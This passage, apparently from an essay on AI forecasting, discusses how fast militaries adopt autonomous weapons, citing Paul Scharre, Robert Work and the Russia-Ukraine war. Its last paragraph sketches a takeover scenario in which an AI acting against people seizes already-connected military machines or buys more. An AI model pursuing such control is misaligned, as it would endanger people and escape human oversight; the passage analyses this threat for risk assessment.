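Scharre's forecast is the most detailed, and he gave reasons to doubt its dates. He said that AI developments he would once have expected around 2040 were already happening, and that the pace of progress kept surprising him. His long timelines depend mainly on militaries changing slowly, as they do in peacetime. He told Sur and colleagues that armies at war have much stronger reasons to adopt new technology and learn much faster whether it works. Ukraine's quick adoption of guidance software fits that view.

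Competition could speed things up further. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary whom Scharre quoted, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals handed decisions to machines that decided faster than people but badly. Russia and Ukraine have been under this kind of pressure for almost five years, and neither is known to have put a machine in command of anything larger than a single attack. Since today's software would command poorly, their restraint doesn't show what they would do with better software.

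An AI acting against people would not have to persuade generals or a procurement office, but it would still start with the machines that people had already built and connected, or whatever it could buy. Slow adoption by armies would therefore limit the number of machines it could take over.
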